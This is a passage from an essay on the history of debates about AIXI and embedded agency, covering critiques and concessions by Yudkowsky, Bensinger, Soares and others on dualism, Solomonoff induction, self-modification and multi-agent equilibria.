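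A prior that favors short programs favors universes in which agents are alike, so the agent does not need to be told that the other player resembles it. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits for them, while a universe with two copies of the same agent needs little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whereas Self-AIXI assumes that it carries none.

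Their agents provably converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe and its similarity to the others. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe. Reflective oracles again provide a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and contains every computable universe. In the abstract, they present these agents as a potential "gold standard for embedded multi-agent learning", echoing Hutter's phrase for AIXI.

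The word "subjective" means that the agent's beliefs may be wrong. An agent that has always defected gets no direct evidence of what its twin would have done if the agent had cooperated, so it may keep a false belief about that, much as AIXI may keep a false belief about a cliff it never approaches.

In the dispute about decision rules, Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is the rational kind for an agent inside its world. They support this with games between similar agents, where it leads to better outcomes. Ten years earlier, Everitt, Leike and Hutter had counted the same reasoning as a failure when it kept an agent from petting a harmless kitten.

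## What the critics granted about AIXI's usefulness

The critics also made concessions, the earliest of them eight years before Orseau and Ring's first paper on embedded agents. Most are in mailing lists and comment threads, where a friendly remark can be mistaken for a larger concession than the writer intended.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Legg in 2003

In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list on artificial general intelligence about a challenge that AIXItl would fail. He described it as fair, physically possible and similar to important situations in the real world. Success would be measured only by reward, so nobody could object that AIXItl had the wrong goal.

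Legg guessed that Yudkowsky would reward AIXItl for judging mathematical statements, including some like Gödel's. A Gödel statement is written for a particular formal system and, if that system is consistent, is true but cannot be proved within it. The physicist Roger Penrose had used such statements to argue that human mathematicians can do something no machine can. Legg thought his own guess "too Penrose like" and supposed that Yudkowsky had a different challenge in mind.

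Yudkowsky thought AIXItl would do well at Legg's test. A mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and a machine can prove that too. The mathematician's belief that the system is consistent rests on induction, because nobody has found a contradiction yet. AIXItl is good at induction. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with something like an ordinary proof system, which would predict the rewards for the first few theorems. After losing reward on a Gödel statement, it would adopt a more complicated method that also used induction. Eventually it would reproduce whatever procedure the examiner used to mark the answers.

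People might do worse than AIXItl at judging Gödel statements. Someone who had correctly answered "true" to a long series of them might, out of habit, give the same answer to one about herself that is true only if she never calls it true. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to "far outperform tl-bounded humans" in any fair contest of this kind.

The comparison favors AIXItl because a tl-bounded human must reason within $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle, the limits on AIXItl's candidate programs, while AIXItl itself runs about $2^l$ times as long. Yudkowsky also assumed that AIXItl could use any method of reasoning within those limits. Hutter's proof covers only candidates that AIXItl proves never overestimate their future reward, and a human way of judging theorems might not have such a proof. Even so, Yudkowsky conceded a whole class of objections. If a trainer can ask a question and mark the answer,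 he expected AIXItl to learn to answer it at least as well as a person with the same limits as its candidates.

His own objection concerned situations where AIXItl meets agents like itself. According to a later summary by LessWrong readers, he argued that AIXI cannot reflect on itself and would therefore do badly in games like the prisoner's dilemma, defecting even against an exact copy. He also joked that AIXI is "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power because it can't recognize itself in a mirror.

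One reader objected that for every game that rewards some feature of an agent, another game makes the same feature useless or harmful. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation, so it isn't a hand-picked example. The game still doesn't isolate dualism as the cause of defection, because an agent that followed causal decision theory would defect even if it knew it was facing its copy.

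Other members of the list had more ordinary reservations, mostly about whether AIXItl could be run in practice, whereas Yudkowsky was asking what it would get wrong if it could. Hutter keeps some of their comments on his website under the title *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One found his work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", because AIXItl has to search through every program up to a given length. Another called it "great stuff" but subtly misleading, because its unstated assumptions lead people to overlook things they should examine more critically. A third estimated that the computation required might be small enough for human-level intelligence on ordinary chips.

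### Bensinger on an ideal that nobody can run

Bensinger opens *The Problem with AIXI* by calling AIXI "one of the most productive pieces of AI exploratory engineering produced in recent years", and adds that it has made discussion of artificial general intelligence more rigorous and precise. Exploratory engineering means working out what a machine could do before anyone can build it. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) expect that people will be no more able to monitor the decisions of future AI systems than they are now to check all of a computer's arithmetic, which is a good reason to look for a design's flaws early. A design can be productive in this sense even if it is wrong, as long as its author has defined it exactly enough for others to find the mistake.

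In an earlier essay, Bensinger asked why anyone should care about Solomonoff induction if no computer can run it. He borrowed an answer from Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, who had described how ideas develop from informal philosophy to exact mathematics to working technology. Solomonoff induction belongs to the mathematical stage. It gives an exact sense in which a long meteorological account of lightning is simpler than the three-word "Thor did it". People can use this ideal to explain why some practical methods of reasoning work better than others.

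Bensinger also gives an argument that no computable predictor could serve as the ideal:

1. Take any computable predictor, A, that gives a probability for the next bit of a sequence.
2. Write a program, B, that runs A and always prints the bit A considers less likely.
3. Write another predictor, C, that runs B and therefore predicts its output perfectly.

A never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so after 1,000 bits it has given the whole sequence a probability of at most $2^{-1000}$, while C has given it a probability of 1. Every computable predictor therefore does infinitely worse than some other computable predictor in the long run. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this because no program can compute its predictions and output the opposite. If B is 500 bits long, the mixture never gives B's output a probability much below $2^{-500}$, however long the sequence becomes.

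This view attributes the main advantage of Solomonoff induction to its uncomputability, which concedes a good deal to Hutter. But it also gives engineers less reason to imitate the method, since no program they write can have that advantage. Bensinger reports that Yudkowsky considered such imitations a dead end for a similar reason. He thought much of intelligence consists of finding efficient ways to compute things, and he did not expect this kind of search to find them.

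Bensinger's praise for the ideal is also conditional. He grants that Solomonoff induction would give flawless answers if run on "an eternal transcendent hypercomputer", but not if run on a machine that the world can damage or change. In *The Problem with AIXI* he says he rejects Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable.

### The remark under "Bridge Collapse"

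Yudkowsky wrote the critics' warmest sentence about Hutter's program in a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), replying to a more hostile comment by Bensinger.

A reader, Adele_L, had suggested that dualism might make a machine safer. A dualist machine looking for more computing power might find its own processor, reprogram it without recognizing it, and destroy itself. Bensinger answered that he worried more that dualist machines would never become generally intelligent. He distinguished researchers who want simple, transparent machines with stable goals from those who will use any messy method that works, and he feared that AIXI would occupy the first group while a messy project overtook them. He granted that the people drawn to dualist designs had the right tastes and skills, but called the designs "shiny objects" that distract them.

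Yudkowsky responded that Schmidhuber and Hutter, who want to build a clean dualist AI, are "much closer" to describing a clean naturalistic one, given unlimited computing power, than Eurisko is to AIXI. A naturalistic AI here means one that understands itself as part of the physical world. Eurisko was a program by Douglas Lenat from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb.

Yudkowsky claims only that Eurisko has further to go than Hutter, without saying how far Hutter still has to go. His remark is also about a theoretical description that assumes unlimited computing power, not a machine. In the next sentence he repeats that AIXI will not work as a conceptual foundation, and says the same of Solomonoff induction.

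He preferred Hutter's approach because a program like Eurisko changes itself in whatever way seems useful, so nobody can specify which of its properties will last. A clean theory at least lets people state such properties and check them. He wanted that theory to be naturalistic because a system's model of how it works is central to its ability to change itself reliably.

Bensinger's essay, above these comments, also keeps part of AIXI's dualism. He wants an agent to keep its sensory data separate from its hypotheses about the world, as AIXI does, and to connect the two with bridge hypotheses. An agent needs some firm distinctions to avoid the opposite mistake of taking ideas like those in TALE-SPIN seriously. This story-writing program from 1976 represented gravity as a character. In one of its stories, an ant falls into a river and his friend, a bird, rescues him. Gravity drowns, because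 it must have been in the river too after pulling the ant in, and the program had no information that gravity could swim or had friends.

Bensinger weakened the charge in two more replies in the thread. He agreed with the commenter V_V that an ordinary agent can represent destruction as a state in which it permanently loses its ability to gain reward. He added that AIXItl's behavior is what ultimately matters, and that if "some crude hack" made its false beliefs harmless, nobody would need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He thus accepted the principle behind the defense that dualism is harmless in practice, but he was not confident that anyone could find such a hack.

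He also told Adele_L that he did not formally understand dualist agents' mistakes well enough to anticipate them. He meant this as a reason not to rely on such agents, but it is equally a reason not to rely on his predictions that they would jump into volcanoes or expect to lift things by telepathy.

### Soares's two claims

Soares used his two games to show that AIXItl can fail inside a world, but he praised AIXI before presenting them. He called it a powerful toy model and thought that, with suitable rewards, it could readily solve computer vision, language recognition and many other hard problems. A single equation covers all of these, which he took as a sign that it captures a very general notion of intelligence. He expected a physical AIXItl to be "an extraordinarily powerful agent".

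In the comments on that post, he reduced most of his concerns about AIXI and AIXItl to two claims: that the model does not quite capture what he was looking for, and that creating artificial general intelligence takes more than building better and better approximations of AIXI. He considered both claims fairly weak and obvious, and was glad that nobody contested them.

His readers had been contesting something else. Cyan understood MIRI to be claiming that people can learn certain facts about the world that Solomonoff induction cannot. This seemed to imply that human learning is not computable, because the hypothesis class contains every computable way of learning. Cyan accepted the whole of Soares's post and objected only to that claim. Soares replied that the post did not make it, and he listed what he thought they could agree on:

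- A Solomonoff inductor outside a computable universe, with enough information, will eventually model that universe perfectly, and an AI that uses it there can act optimally.
- An inductor inside its universe cannot consider any hypothesis that describes the universe perfectly, so an agent that relies on it loses this guarantee.
- No other method would restore the guarantee for an agent inside its universe. Solomonoff induction can still lead to a good approximate model there.

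The first point grants AIXI more than its defenders can prove, given Orseau's result that AIXI does not always come to act optimally.

The argument resumed when Cyan quoted Soares's earlier statement that such an agent could not understand how heat might cause errors in its memory, and Soares stood by it. They kept arguing until Cyan worked through a program that simulates the whole robot and conceded that its output voltages would come from AIXI's choices, not from the simulated computer. Cyan later became unsure whether this was the right reading of Hutter's formula.

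Soares disagreed with his MIRI colleagues about the source of the problem. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating from a particular prior, and he did not object to the updating. He doubted that program length gives the right prior, but conceded that it might. Yudkowsky had already written that Solomonoff induction would not work as a foundation.

In the same thread, V_V proposed a way for AIXI to think about being changed. Its hypothesis class includes programs in which, after a certain time, the world ignores AIXI's actions and a successor controls the robot's motors. AIXI could then influence later events only by affecting the successor beforehand, which is close to planning a change to itself. A reader who had sided with Soares conceded that AIXI considers such hypotheses. But the successor must be computable, so it cannot be AIXI, and AIXI would need to believe in the successor before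 the change, when it has no evidence for it.

The same reader granted that AIXI is not the only agent that can make fatal mistakes. For any first action, one computable world punishes an agent forever for taking it and another punishes an agent forever for not taking it, so no agent can do well in both. V_V replied that, in that case, they did not really disagree.

A third commenter rejected the idea that AIXI lacks a special kind of induction that people have. After Soares replied, the commenter found that they agreed on most of the questions they could state precisely. The commenter called AIXI "the dumbest program that is still capable of learning the right behavior eventually" and suspected Soares of overestimating AIXItl. Soares said that he spent little time thinking about AIXI and was not trying to develop a naturalized form of induction in that post. He had written it partly because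 he wanted to collaborate with researchers who found AIXI interesting.

### Unlimited computing power in the critics' own work

The critics also study machines that nobody can build. Bensinger imagines AIXI running on a computer in another universe, and Soares discusses a version of Botworld in which a robot could run it. They do this to rule out a lack of computing time as the reason an agent fails. If it would fail even with unlimited time, the mistake must be in its definition or in how someone connected it to the world.

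Soares also had a practical reason. In 2014 he saw no clear path to artificial general intelligence, so he and Fallenstein looked for problems they could already study in exactly specified toy models, such as games between programs that can read each other's code, or how an agent can trust its own reasoning about a changed version of itself. Yudkowsky's comment about Hutter suggests the same order of work, since the goal he names is to describe a naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power.

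Hutter's specification defense shares the critics' premise that researchers can first ask what the right answer would be with unlimited computing power, and deal with computational limits later. The critics therefore can't dismiss AIXI merely because it is uncomputable. Hutter thought that his theory had reduced AI to computational questions, but the critics think researchers still have to define how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about.

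Assuming unlimited computing power causes difficulties for the critics too. Soares's HeatingUp game requires an agent to think less, but an agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is smaller than its world, yet reflective AIXI, MIRI's own repair, also has unlimited computing power. Critics who study unbounded agents therefore leave out part of what it means to be inside the world, though a smaller part than Hutter did.

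Demski and Garrabrant write that AIXI "gives a good theoretical model for how agents like Alexei work". They use it as both a foil and an inspiration because they feel they understand how such an agent works. AIXI is a useful foil because its formula consists of definite steps, and one can check whether Emmy, the embedded agent, could take each of them. It can inspire because the formula defines both what an agent should believe and how it should choose, and nobody has an equally complete formula for Emmy. They praise AIXI as a theory of Alexei, but not of any agent that people could build.

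Because of AIXI's limits, Soares preferred to work with models that others had designed for studying self-modification, such as Orseau and Ring's. Wyeth argues instead that researchers should study AIXI's failures in mathematical detail, as complexity theorists do when they prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. Soares did not rule this out, and wrote that MIRI would be delighted to collaborate on variants of AIXI that can handle his games.

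### The claim that no critic granted

None of these critics accepted that AIXI is the right ideal for a physical agent, or that a machine necessarily gets better at acting in the world as it becomes more like AIXI. Soares considered the strongest defense of that claim, in which researchers would leave AIXI outside the world, on an imaginary hypercomputer, and rate each real agent by how close it comes to AIXI's performance. AIXI would then never have to survive a falling anvil or let Omega inspect its registers.

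Soares answered that Legg and Hutter's measure also assumes the agent is separate from its environment, so it does not directly apply to an agent with a body. In the Precommitment game, for example, Omega's response depends on the code in the robot's registers. An AIXI outside the world has no registers for Omega to read, so someone must decide what Omega sees instead before comparing AIXI's score with the robot's. He thought researchers might be able to adapt the measure, but he did not know how in general and expected the most difficulty where an agent has to modify itself.
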